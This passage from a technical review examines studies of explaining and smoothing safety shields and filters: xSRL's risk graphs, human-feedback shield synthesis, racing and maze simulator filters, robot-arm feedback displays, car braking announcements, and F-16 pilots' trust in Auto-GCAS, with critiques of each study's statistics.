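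The benefit of following preferences comes partly from what the ratings measure. Someone who asks a robot to keep north and sees it do so will naturally say that it behaved as expected. The paper's abstract also states that greater transparency leads to higher ratings for safety, comfort and reliability. But the researchers varied preferences and explanations, and measured transparency as one of the ratings. People may give higher ratings on every measure to a robot that does what they asked.

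Two years later, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues published a journal article on the same method, *What is behind the curtain?* (2025). It also reports 26 participants and the same main findings, so it is probably a fuller account of the same experiment rather than a replication.

### Building shields from people's feedback

If people care more about what a robot does than about its reasons, designers could adapt the shield to people instead of explaining it to them. A group at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, had already tried this in two projects.

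Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that formally verified shields are usually too strict because they treat the environment as an opponent. Their shield has an adjustable setting, such as the minimum distance a robot must keep from people. The software trains the robot with one setting, shows people examples of the resulting behaviour, and adjusts the setting according to their feedback. It repeats these steps until the setting stabilises.

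Pek (2022), a co-author, gives the details in the lecture slides *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*. People rate the behaviour on a scale from "very unsafe" to "very safe", and the software converts each rating into a suggested setting. The new setting is an average of the old one and the suggestions, weighted by how certain each is. For example, if the shield limits a lunar lander's main engine to 90% of full power, the ratings point to 80%, and both figures are equally certain, the new limit is 85%. In a test of this kind with simulated users, the setting still converged when half the feedback was random, but more slowly.

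In two user studies with a robot that moves around people, the method produced behaviour that participants perceived as safe. But perceived safety can differ from actual safety. If people misjudge how quickly a robot can reach them, their ratings may lead to a shield that lets it come too close. The method doesn't need explanations to gain people's acceptance, so it gives them no information they could use to correct such mistakes.

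van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, asked people for rules instead of ratings. A simulated kitchen robot had learned three tasks and then failed at each because something in the kitchen had changed. For example, it got stuck on a carpet while delivering coffee. The robot showed people a picture of the kitchen, listed the actions it had taken, and asked how it could avoid the failure in future. The researchers then turned answers into shields, such as one that forbids moving onto carpet, and retrained the robot with them.

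The 28 participants, recruited online, had little or no programming experience. On average, 77% of them correctly explained why the robot had failed. For the salad task, 71% gave a working rule in plain English, and 61% did so for each of the other two tasks. These results are better than people usually achieve with temporal logic, although the failures were simple and drew on everyday knowledge. Even participants who gave correct answers struggled to assemble the rule from visual programming blocks.

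Asking people to explain and repair a failure is a harder test of understanding than asking whether they understood it. The format of the explanation also mattered. In a pilot study, people struggled to understand the carpet failure from a still picture, so the researchers added an animation of the robot getting stuck.

A developer who judges shields by training results alone can pick a bad one. For the coffee task, a participant suggested an incorrect rule, that the robot move one tile down, one right and one up. Retraining with this rule was faster and earned more reward than retraining with the correct one, because the moves happened to bring the robot to its destination. In a kitchen with a different layout, the same moves might take it further away. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing each new shield in a range of scenarios. They did not measure trust.

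### Learned estimates of task value and risk

A formal shield needs a world model to compute risks. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, a paper presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2025, instead learn the risks from an agent's experience and use them both to explain the agent and to protect it. They train two functions, called critics, for an agent that has already learned its task. The task critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect after a given action. The risk critic estimates how much harm will follow:

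Q_risk(s, a) = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs of safety violations now, one step later, two steps later and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives distant harm less weight. The average is over the possible outcomes if the agent takes action a and then carries on as usual. In this setting a run ends at the first violation. If a violation has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.9, a 50% chance of a collision ten steps from now gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. A 17% chance of an immediate collision gives about the same risk.

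Training reduces the difference between the critic's estimate for the current action and the immediate cost plus γ times its estimate for the next action. The formula in the paper omits both the immediate cost and γ. This is presumably a misprint, because a critic that gave the same estimate in every case would then have zero error.

The risk critic estimates the risk of an action given the agent's usual policy, whereas a formal shield calculates the risk as if the agent will take the safest actions afterwards. If an action brings a car close to an obstacle but leaves it able to brake, the formal risk is low, but the critic's estimate is high if this agent tends not to brake. The critic may therefore be more useful for predicting what the agent will do, but it learns from samples and its estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

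In the protective part, a separate safety policy picks another action if the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action exceeds a fixed limit. The designers choose the limit for each environment by testing several values. Shefin and colleagues call this a shield, but it has no world model or proof, so it is a safety filter in the wider sense. As described, it also doesn't check the replacement action's estimated risk.

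xSRL's explanation is a graph. CAPS, an earlier method by the same team, records the agent's behaviour, groups similar states, and describes each group in English with phrases that users supply. Each group becomes a node, and arrows show the agent's actions and how likely they are to lead from one group to another. xSRL adds the average task value and risk to each node. When the agent has a separate safety policy, each arrow is also labelled a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the decisions in that group.

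Averages and majority labels can hide the cases that an operator needs to know about. If nine states in a group have a risk of 0.05 and one has a risk of 0.9, the node shows the average, 0.135. If the safety policy steps in at four of the ten states, the arrow is still labeled "task decision".

### How closely the graph matches the agent

Shefin and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments in which an agent must reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. When they forced harmful actions on the agent in half of the states that the graph marked as risky, its safety score fell by about 72%. They then patched the agent using three methods. AdvExRL uses a separate safety policy trained to act as differently as possible from an attacker. RRL-MF uses a separate safety policy based on expert demonstrations. SQRL trains the agent for reward and safety together.

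The researchers measured fidelity by comparing the graphs with about 2,000 steps of each agent's behaviour. The first two rows show how often the graph predicted the agent's action and how often it identified the policy that chose that action. The other two rows show the normalised error in the graph's estimates, where lower is better.

| | Unpatched, no attack | Unpatched, under attack | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
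|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action predicted | 63.4% | 42.8% | 34.25% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Policy identified | – | – | 59.2% | 94.7% | – |
| Error in risk | 44.5% | 43.1% | 33.2% | 48.4% | 62.8% |
| Error in task value | 30.4% | 39.2% | 32.6% | 27.4% | 25.6% |

The graph predicted only about a third of the actions for each of the three patched agents. The paper's introduction gives the error in risk as less than 33.5%, but this is true only of AdvExRL, and the other errors range from 43.1% to 62.8%. The graph identified the responsible policy 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF, largely because the task policy made most of the decisions, so the label "task decision" was nearly always right. For AdvExRL, where the safety policy apparently intervened more often, the label was wrong about 40% of the time.

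The decision trees of Rieder and colleagues, by contrast, agree with their shield in every state. xSRL works without a world model, so it can be used in many more settings, but an operator who relies on its graph will often be wrong about what the agent does and why. The test also seems to compare the graph's averages with the critic's own estimates for individual states, so it would not reveal whether the critic consistently underestimated how often the agent crashes.

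### What viewers understood

The user study assigned 270 participants, some of them students and others recruited online, to nine conditions, each pairing one of three kinds of explanation with one of the three patched agents. Local explanations gave the task value and risk at the moments of highest risk. Global explanations consisted of the CAPS graph. The xSRL graph combined both kinds.

Participants first watched three videos of the agent: one where it succeeded without an attack, one where it failed under attack, and one where it succeeded under attack with a patch. They then answered three questions about the unpatched agent under attack and the same three about the patched one: what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. A fourth question asked which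 of the two agents was safer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Local | Global (CAPS) | Combined (xSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three questions, unpatched agents | 48.14% | 60.37% | 60.37% |
| First three questions, patched agents | 68.88% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| – AdvExRL | 74.44% | 80% | 81.1% |
| – RRL-MF | 68.8% | 40.2% (as printed) | 78.9% |
| – SQRL | 63.3% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
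| Safer agent chosen, AdvExRL | 40% | 83.33% | 70% |
| Safer agent chosen, RRL-MF | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| Safer agent chosen, SQRL | 76.67% | 80% | 83.33% |

The 40.2% for the global explanation of RRL-MF is almost certainly a mistake. The three agents should average 73.7%, which requires a figure of about 67.8%. Thirty people answered three questions each, giving 90 answers per condition. Of these, 61 correct answers would make 67.8%, but no whole number of correct answers makes 40.2%. The conference proceedings and the preprint by Shefin and colleagues both print 40.2%. If that figure were right, the combined explanation would have nearly doubled people's understanding of this agent. With the corrected figure, the gain is 11 points.

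Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation is the most effective. For patched agents, it led to 209 correct answers out of 270, compared with 199 for the global explanation. They report no significance tests, and even if every answer were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in three. Nearly all of the gap comes from RRL-MF, and there is no gap for unpatched agents. The evidence that a graph helps more than local numbers is stronger, particularly for unpatched agents, where the graph raised correct answers from 130 to 163. The study therefore gives some reason to show people an overview of an agent's behaviour, but little evidence that adding learned risk estimates to the overview helped.

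Choosing the safer of two agents is closer to a decision an operator might face. On this task, global explanations led to 76 correct choices out of 90, combined explanations to 73, and local explanations to 63. Only 12 of the 30 people who saw local explanations of AdvExRL chose the patched agent, fewer than the 15 or so expected from guessing, even though AdvExRL was the safest agent in the researchers' own tests under attack. Perhaps people who see only an agent's riskiest moments conclude that it is dangerous, although local explanations worked very well for RRL-MF.

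Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The reported share of confident responses was 52.6% for local explanations of AdvExRL, where most people chose wrongly, and 42.86% for global explanations of SQRL, where 80% chose correctly. According to the paper's text, confidence was above 50% in every condition except local explanations of AdvExRL, but in its table that condition is above 50% and three others are below.

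The paper reports no condition without an explanation, so it is hard to tell how much any of the explanations contributed. Participants had already seen videos of the unpatched agent failing under attack and the patched one succeeding. Anyone who remembered them could have answered at least two of the four questions (whether the agent would succeed and which agent was safer) without looking at an explanation. Shefin and colleagues think that seeing the final outcome directly influenced participants' choice of the safer agent.

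The paper presents its fidelity tests and comprehension questions as evidence of trust, but the study used no trust questionnaire, and no participant had to decide whether to let the agent continue. Understanding an agent may well reduce trust in it. For example, a participant who correctly predicts that an unpatched agent will crash has understood it and has good reason not to trust it.

*xSRL* could easily have added a control group by showing the videos alone to another 90 people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial of this kind, though its agent, which gathers ingredients and follows recipes in a game, has no shield. Of the 70 participants, 37 received explanations and 33 did not. The researchers set out to compare how accurately the two groups recognised the causes of the agent's failures, and they treated trust, satisfaction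 and mental effort as separate outcomes.

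## Experiments on sudden interventions by cars and robots

In most laboratory studies of shields with explanations, people watch an agent and rate it afterwards. In other experiments, people control a simulated car or a robot arm while a system changes their commands. A shield normally corrects an AI agent while a person supervises, but these systems correct the person. Most of them also lack a proof of safety. Findings about abruptness, timing and distraction probably apply to an operator who sees a shield intervene, but findings about the sense of control apply less well, since a supervisor who isn't steering has less control to lose.

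### Two safety filters on a racetrack

Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared two safety filters in a realistic racing simulator, where people drove around the Silverstone circuit with one opponent on the track. Both filters rely on a learned safety value, V(s). This is the smallest gap the car would leave to the edge of the track or the opponent if the safest possible driver took over in state s. If the value is positive, the car can still avoid an accident, and if it is negative, an accident is inevitable. A related value, Q(s, a), gives the smallest gap if the person's action a comes first and the safest driving follows. Like the risk computed by a formal shield, these values assume that the safest actions come next, but they measure distance instead of probability.

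The last-moment filter does nothing while V(s) is above zero. When the value reaches zero, the filter takes over completely and applies the safest action, whatever the driver is doing. The human-centred filter permits any action that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ γ × V(s)

and otherwise substitutes the permitted action closest to the driver's own. The number γ sets how much of the gap must remain after each step, and the researchers chose 0.7.

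Suppose the safest driving from here would keep a gap of 2 metres. If the driver's steering would reduce that to 1.5 metres, the human-centred filter allows it, because the limit is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 metres. If the steering would reduce it to 1 metre, the filter turns the wheel just enough to keep 1.4 metres. The last-moment filter wouldn't intervene in either case, since the car can still be saved. But the difference in timing is probably small, because the filters act 30 times a second and the formula would allow a gap of 2 metres to shrink to about 6 centimetres in a third of a second. The human-centred filter therefore spreads its correction over several small steps, but starts only shortly before the danger.

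Neither filter comes with a guarantee, because a neural network learned the values from more than three weeks of simulated driving. The values were also too inaccurate for the filter to search all possible actions for the permitted one closest to the driver's, and safety suffered when the researchers tried this. They instead restricted the search to mixtures of the driver's action and the safest action, so the filter moves the driver's action part of the way towards what the last-moment filter would have done.

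Both filters showed their corrections on screen in the same way. A horizontal arrow showed the change to the steering and a vertical arrow showed the change to the throttle or brakes, with longer arrows for larger changes. The experiment therefore compares two ways of intervening. It can't show the effect of explaining an intervention, because every group that drove with a filter also saw the arrows. The arrows also showed only what the filter had changed, without giving a reason for the change.

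### What the drivers felt

The study had 83 participants: 29 drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with the last-moment filter and 25 with none. Most had driven a car but never raced. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, and five more minutes without help. Before the middle session, participants learned only that they might receive AI assistance, so the group without a filter also served as a placebo group. For each quality, participants rated two opposite statements on a five-point scale, such as "I trusted the AI Assistant to keep me safe throughout the race" and a statement about feeling uneasy.

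The table shows how the human-centred filter compared with the two alternatives in the middle session. A dash means no significant difference.

| | Compared with no filter | Compared with last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and off-track incidents per minute | fewer | – |
| Collisions with the opponent | – | – |
| Sense of control | – | higher |
| Smoothness | – | higher |
| Satisfaction | higher | higher |
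| Trust in the assistant | higher | – |
| Competence of the assistant | higher | – |

The human-centred filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the session compared with 19.7%, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers evidently minded many small corrections less than a few large ones. Drivers using this filter felt about as much in control as people who had full control.

The results for trust are weaker. Drivers trusted the human-centred filter more than the placebo group trusted its assistant, which did not exist. The last-moment filter scored between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Oh and colleagues suggest that its jerky interventions made it seem less trustworthy, which is possible, but the difference could be due to chance. They also found that drivers rated the last-moment filter as less predictable than the placebo. However, drivers' answers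 to the two statements about predictability were so inconsistent that the rating may not measure predictability at all. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Results from the last session, which had no filter, suggest that driving with one may have a drawback. Drivers who had never had a filter kept improving their lap times, while both filter groups became slower, but the differences were not significant. This pattern is closer to a loss of practice than to the tendency toward over-reliance that Oh and colleagues describe. The experiment did not test whether drivers would accept a wrong correction, because they could not refuse any.

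### A guarantee without an explanation

*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to a verified shield. Its controller calculates a robot's safe states in advance, a set much like the winning region of a safety game. At each moment, it applies the command closest to the user's that keeps the robot in those states.

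The researchers had 66 people steer a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick, once with the controller and once without. They didn't explain the controller's interventions to participants. With the controller on, the robot never collided, and participants found the task less demanding, felt safer and finished sooner, even though the comparison left out the time that unassisted users lost to collisions. They also agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions", even though nothing altered their actions when the controller was off. Perhaps they judged this by whether the robot ended up where they wanted, which it didn't when it hit a wall.

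Chaubey and colleagues present the results as evidence of greater trust, but the relevant item measured only whether people felt safe avoiding obstacles. A better sign of reliance is one participant's remark that they chose a conservative route without assistance and a "more aggressive (and shorter)" one with it. The aggressive route was sensible in a simulation whose model was exact. In a real machine with an error in its model, a driver with the same confidence would use up the safety margin that a careful driver leaves. People who had used the controller first were also slower when they later drove without it, which is consistent with the tentative result from the racetrack.

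People can evidently trust filters of this kind without being told why they intervene. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) built one for robot arms that follow a mixture of the operator's commands and the robot's own. The mixture can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. If the operator steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the average goes straight into it, so the filter checks the command after mixing. In a virtual-reality study, participants reported more trust, a greater sense of safety and less interference when using this system than when controlling the arm alone.

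In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a study of assisted navigation, one form of assistance had about the same collision rate as direct control, but participants rated it as much less safe. People may rate an intervention as less safe because they dislike it, even if it adds no danger, so a pleasant one could also get higher safety ratings without preventing any accidents.

### A car that announces its braking

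Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, kept the intervention the same and changed the explanation. They recruited 64 students with driving licences, aged 18 to 27, for a simulator at Stanford University. Each drove a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and a highway. When debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared, the car braked by itself, and a voice gave one of three messages about a second beforehand:

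- "Car is braking" (how the car is acting)
- "Obstacle ahead" (why it is acting)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both)

A fourth group heard nothing. Each group had 16 people, and the design let the researchers estimate the effect of each kind of information and check whether the two interact.

Drivers who heard a reason rated the car more highly. The researchers asked them how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described it, on a scale from 1 to 10. The published scores must be totals out of 40, because the paper calls them averages but they are too high for a 10-point scale. They were 24.32 with a reason and 21.35 without, a difference of about 0.7 points per word (p < 0.05). The paper treats this score as a measure of trust, although "dominant" is an odd word to include.

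The messages also affected how people drove. The researchers counted how often drivers strayed over the edge of the road, an error unrelated to the automatic braking. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking did this 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among drivers who did not hear that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues think "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to passively leave everything to the car, including steering, which was not automated. If so, a short announcement from a shield could make an operator less watchful in areas the shield doesn't cover.

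The drivers who heard both kinds of information drove most safely but felt worst, while those who heard only the reason felt best. The researchers suggest that the longer message was too much to take in while driving, and they recommend it only for critical situations, where safety matters more than comfort.

Of the six measures of safe driving the researchers tested, only road-edge excursions showed a significant effect. The published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.011, which would miss the threshold of about 0.008 after correcting for six measures. For feelings, the paper reports p < 0.001, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. The paper also states that higher scores mean better feelings, yet reports a score of 15.57 for the group that felt worst and 11.75 for the group that felt best. The researchers probably forgot to reverse the scale, which combined ratings of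 how anxious, annoyed and frustrated people felt. The split between liking a message and driving safely with it is therefore interesting but far from established.

The car also braked only when it had a good reason to, so the experiment could not test whether announcing "Obstacle ahead" would have helped drivers notice a false alarm.

### Before, during and after

None of Koo's drivers received an explanation after the car had braked. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a simulator study that varied the timing. Participants rode in an autonomous car that encountered events such as an approaching police vehicle or a swerving car. The car explained its plan before reacting, explained it afterwards, reacted without an explanation, or asked for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action, although the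 researchers had expected trust to rise with the amount of information. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much".

Explanations after the fact did seem to matter in an experiment by Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*. They showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot, first following its planned path and then departing from it. The person working with the robot debriefed it after each search, and the researchers tested four explanation conditions in the debriefing after the departure. Trust fell after the robot departed from its path, as did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity, and participants assigned more of the responsibility to the robot and less to the person. *Explanations and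 trust* reports that trust fell least when the robot's explanation for leaving the path highlighted its awareness of its surroundings.

The two findings are compatible. Lyons and colleagues found that some late explanations limit the damage to trust better than others, but they did not test whether an early explanation would have prevented it. The events also differ. A passenger can probably see why a car slows down for a police vehicle, so a later explanation adds little. When a robot leaves its path for no visible reason, people don't know why until someone explains. Correct blocks by a shield can be just as puzzling, so late explanations may be more useful for shields than the Michigan result suggests.

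Limiting a loss of trust isn't always desirable. A robot that departs from its plan may be responding cleverly to a blocked corridor, or its navigation software may be faulty, and trust should fall in the second case. People watching a video can't check whether the robot detected anything, so an explanation that mentions its awareness of the surroundings might reassure them equally well in both cases.

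Explaining a post-shield's intervention early is difficult because the shield can't announce that it will replace an action until the agent has chosen that action, and by then there may be no time for a sentence. But the shield's table is ready in advance, so the system could announce the restriction when the car enters a critical state ("only braking is permitted from here"), before the agent has tried anything else. This would produce many announcements about blocks that never happen. Oh and colleagues propose a similar layer of cues for human drivers, which would coach them before the filter has to intervene. They expect this to reduce dependence on the filter because the driver still makes the correction, but they haven't tested it.

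### Explanations that compete with the task

People who receive an explanation during an action have to divide their attention between the two. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a robot arm that helps its user pick up objects. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the user wants, and the arm's movement combines the joystick input with the robot's own steering toward that object. The more confident the robot is in its guess, the more it controls the movement. If the guess is wrong, the arm pulls toward the wrong object, and the user may not know why.

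The researchers kept the controller the same and varied the feedback. A screen or a voice gave either the robot's best guess (sparse feedback) or the competing guesses with their probabilities (rich feedback). For example, rich voice feedback might give 60 percent confidence that the user wanted the bottle and 40 percent that they wanted the cup. The 25 participants also used the system without feedback and steered the arm without assistance. Their two tasks were putting groceries on shelves and sorting rubbish from a cluttered table.

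All four kinds of feedback helped people work with the robot. It guessed the user's goal correctly more of the time and changed its guess less often. The guessing software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from users steering more clearly when they saw or heard a wrong guess. No kind of feedback was significantly better than another on these measures, which suggests that people benefited from knowing the robot's guess and that adding the probabilities had no measurable benefit.

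Trust rose significantly in only one of eight comparisons with the version without feedback. In the sorting task, the sparse visual display raised trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.033 after correction). In the shelving task, the same display raised it from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant. Because the two gains are so similar, there is little reason to think the display builds trust in only one of the tasks. The study suggests that people can coordinate better with a machine without trusting it much more.

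Preferences depended on the task. On the shelving task, 52% of participants liked the rich visual display best and 24% the sparse one. On the cluttered table, 48% preferred the sparse display and only 16% the rich one. Few people wanted the rich voice in either task, and one participant found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". A voice is harder to ignore than a screen, which people can look at only when they need it. This fits Koo's finding that drivers felt worst with the fullest message, and it is a reason to show an operator one sentence when the shield blocks an action and keep the decision tree for later.

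Feedback can also work without words or numbers. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a guidance field that conveys the robot's intentions while the operator is steering. In interviews, 10 participants preferred this version, one preferred ordinary assistance, and one preferred no assistance. Participants also rated it higher for mutual understanding and trust.

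People seem to expect explanations to increase trust more than they did in these experiments. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed that they would trust an autonomous vehicle significantly more if it could explain its actions. They may be right about a car whose behaviour they would otherwise not understand, but they were predicting their own reactions. The measured effects are smaller and depend on the format of the explanation.

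A wrong explanation can also do harm. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports a simulated driving study with 232 participants in which errors in a car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it, less willing to rely on it instead of taking control, less satisfied with the explanations and less confident in its driving. Whether this reaction is appropriate depends on the source of the error. If the car misidentified an obstacle, both its explanation and its driving deserve less confidence. But if a language model misstated the reason for a correct block, the unfaithful explanation could reduce appropriate reliance on a shield that had worked properly, even if it persuaded nobody.

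### Smoother intervention or better explanation

The evidence slightly favours smooth interventions over explanations for gaining acceptance. On the racetrack, a gentler filter improved participants' sense of control and satisfaction, with no change to the rule for the arrows. With the robot arm, improving the feedback without changing the controller rarely produced a significant gain in trust. People accepted the maze controller even though it explained nothing. The robot that followed people's preferences in a grid also gained more from its behaviour than from the reasons it gave.

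This comparison is limited because the studies used different tasks, scales and participants. Some of the advantage of smoothness is also nearly true by definition, since drivers were bound to rate a smoother filter as smoother. Drivers did not trust the smoother filter significantly more than the abrupt one. To settle the question, researchers could assign drivers to an abrupt or a smooth filter, each with or without reasons for its interventions, and measure the effects on the same scale. Some of the interventions would have to be unnecessary, and drivers would need a way to override them.

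A smooth filter could make needless interventions harder to notice. A sudden takeover is unpleasant, but the driver knows roughly when it happened. Small corrections during almost a third of a session are easy to miss, and a driver who misses them may credit their own skill for a good line through a corner. Displays such as the arrows may therefore matter more for a smooth filter, even if they don't improve satisfaction.

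A smooth filter is also harder to explain faithfully. When the last-moment filter intervenes, the explanation is that the car had reached the last point from which it could avoid an accident. The human-centred filter often intervenes while there is still room, because the safety margin is shrinking faster than γ allows. "You were about to leave the track" would then be a more persuasive explanation, but a false one. The true explanation includes the value of γ, which the researchers picked because it felt right to them in a preliminary trial and later checked against measures of control and comfort.

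An intervention can be smooth only if the action can be adjusted gradually. A filter can turn a steering wheel by two degrees instead of ten, but a guardrail can't scale down deleting a folder or sending an email. It could still soften the intervention by asking for confirmation or by moving the folder somewhere the user can recover it. When neither is possible, the guardrail has to block the action outright, and the user can judge the intervention only by the explanation.

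## What pilots and drivers report about automatic intervention

Fighter pilots have flown for years with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) and their lives depend on it, whereas participants in a simulator study use a system for minutes and have little to lose if it fails. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has passed out under high acceleration, has lost track of which way is up, or is concentrating on something else. Such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

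The US Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2014, after about three decades of development. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by ASASI, an association of air safety investigators, reports that the system at first met "fierce resistance" from pilots. Pilots can switch it off, so their trust partly determines whether it protects them.

### How the system decides to act

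The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the software scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts a recovery at the last instant. The aircraft levels its wings and pulls up at 5 g, as pilots learn to do.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warning systems had not solved the problem because they gave false alarms and were useless to an unconscious pilot. The designers of Auto-GCAS followed three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would not have accepted a system that interfered with missions. A formal shield reverses this order by enforcing the safety rule first and then permitting as much as it can.

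To find out when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance, the designers had pilots fly toward terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point at which a full-strength recovery still clears the ground. As an invented example, suppose pilots in a certain dive always pull up at least 1.5 seconds before that last point. The system can then start its recovery within those 1.5 seconds without annoying alert pilots, because they would already have pulled up. An activation is therefore a sign that something may be wrong with the pilot.

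Before the system acts, two chevrons (arrowheads) appear on the pilot's head-up display, a transparent screen at eye level. They move toward each other as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to engage. They don't show why the system will act, but the pilot can usually see the ground and work out the reason.

The flight tests ended in 2010. According to Air Combat Command, they included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate in the situations the testers chose would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. The design doesn't cover every situation, and Lyons and colleagues write that it was meant to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record.

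### Three years of surveys and interviews

Lyons and colleagues first interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre. These pilots were experts who had watched the system work many times, so acceptance by ordinary squadrons was a harder test.

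The follow-up study ran from 2015 to 2018 and sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises it year by year. The activation figures are presumably the share of pilots who had experienced at least one activation.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | highly variable, moderate at best | moderate to high | very high and universal |
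| Activations | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Pilots' knowledge | little, with much confusion | growing | system part of the pilot curriculum |

Errors early in the first year made pilots uncertain, and some units flew with the system off. Good and bad stories about it circulated. An early save raised trust considerably, as did the high standing of the people who had tested the system. Pilots also needed technical information to work out what had caused the errors.

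*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analysed that year's interviews and concluded that pilots generally trusted the system "appropriately". Pilots kept a healthy scepticism, attributed faults to hardware problems and took into account the lives saved. This is compatible with Lyons's description of moderate trust, because moderate trust may well be appropriate for a new system with early errors. But interviews can't show whether pilots relied on the system appropriately, because they don't record what pilots did. Blaming hardware may also be too generous to the system, because a failed component can keep it from preventing a crash however good the software is.

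Pilots reported that activations did not harm reputation, which the researchers had not expected. If this refers to the pilots' own standing among colleagues, they have one less reason to switch the system off.

Lyons describes a student's save, captured on video, as the tipping point in the second year. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary". The save was probably the one reported in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016), which refers readers to a head-up display recording. Air Force Reserve Command reports that a pilot saved by the system came with his instructor from a training squadron in Arizona to visit the unit at Edwards that had tested it. They met in an auditorium named after one of the unit's pilots, who died in 2001 when a jet without the system crashed into terrain.

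Pilots also learned what a recovery feels like by using a button, added in the upgrade, that starts one on demand. Instructors had them press it in training. Jedick, a doctor who flew in an F-16 with this feature, describes a demonstration in *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. The pilot rolled the aircraft upside down at about 20,000 feet, began a steep dive and pressed the button, and the computer took over at once. This teaches pilots how the aircraft will move in an emergency, but it doesn't show them whether the system will detect one.

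### What counts as a save

AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official tally as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The F-35 received the system in 2019. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to photo captions in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The US Navy is about to install the system on two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

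Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The system activated in three incidents with F-22 fighters between 2016 and 2021. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one as definite, even though it helped develop the software and has an interest in a high count. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* identifies the definite save as an incident in 2020. In the other two cases, the system may have acted a moment before the pilot would have, which would make the activation harmless but unnecessary.

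The tally also leaves out needless activations and the crashes that the system failed to prevent, both of which an engineer would want to compare with it. Little was known about activations outside flight tests when the field study began, and the researchers passed on what they collected to the organisations involved.

Some activations were needless. In the second year, pilots grew concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, and a fix was still on its way in the third. Trust kept rising anyway, which Lyons attributes to pilots being able to understand the nuisance, predict it and do something about it. This qualifies what the test pilots reported, because false alarms may do less damage to trust once people know when to expect them. However, saves were accumulating over the same period and may have outweighed the annoyance.

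### When the warning becomes a tool

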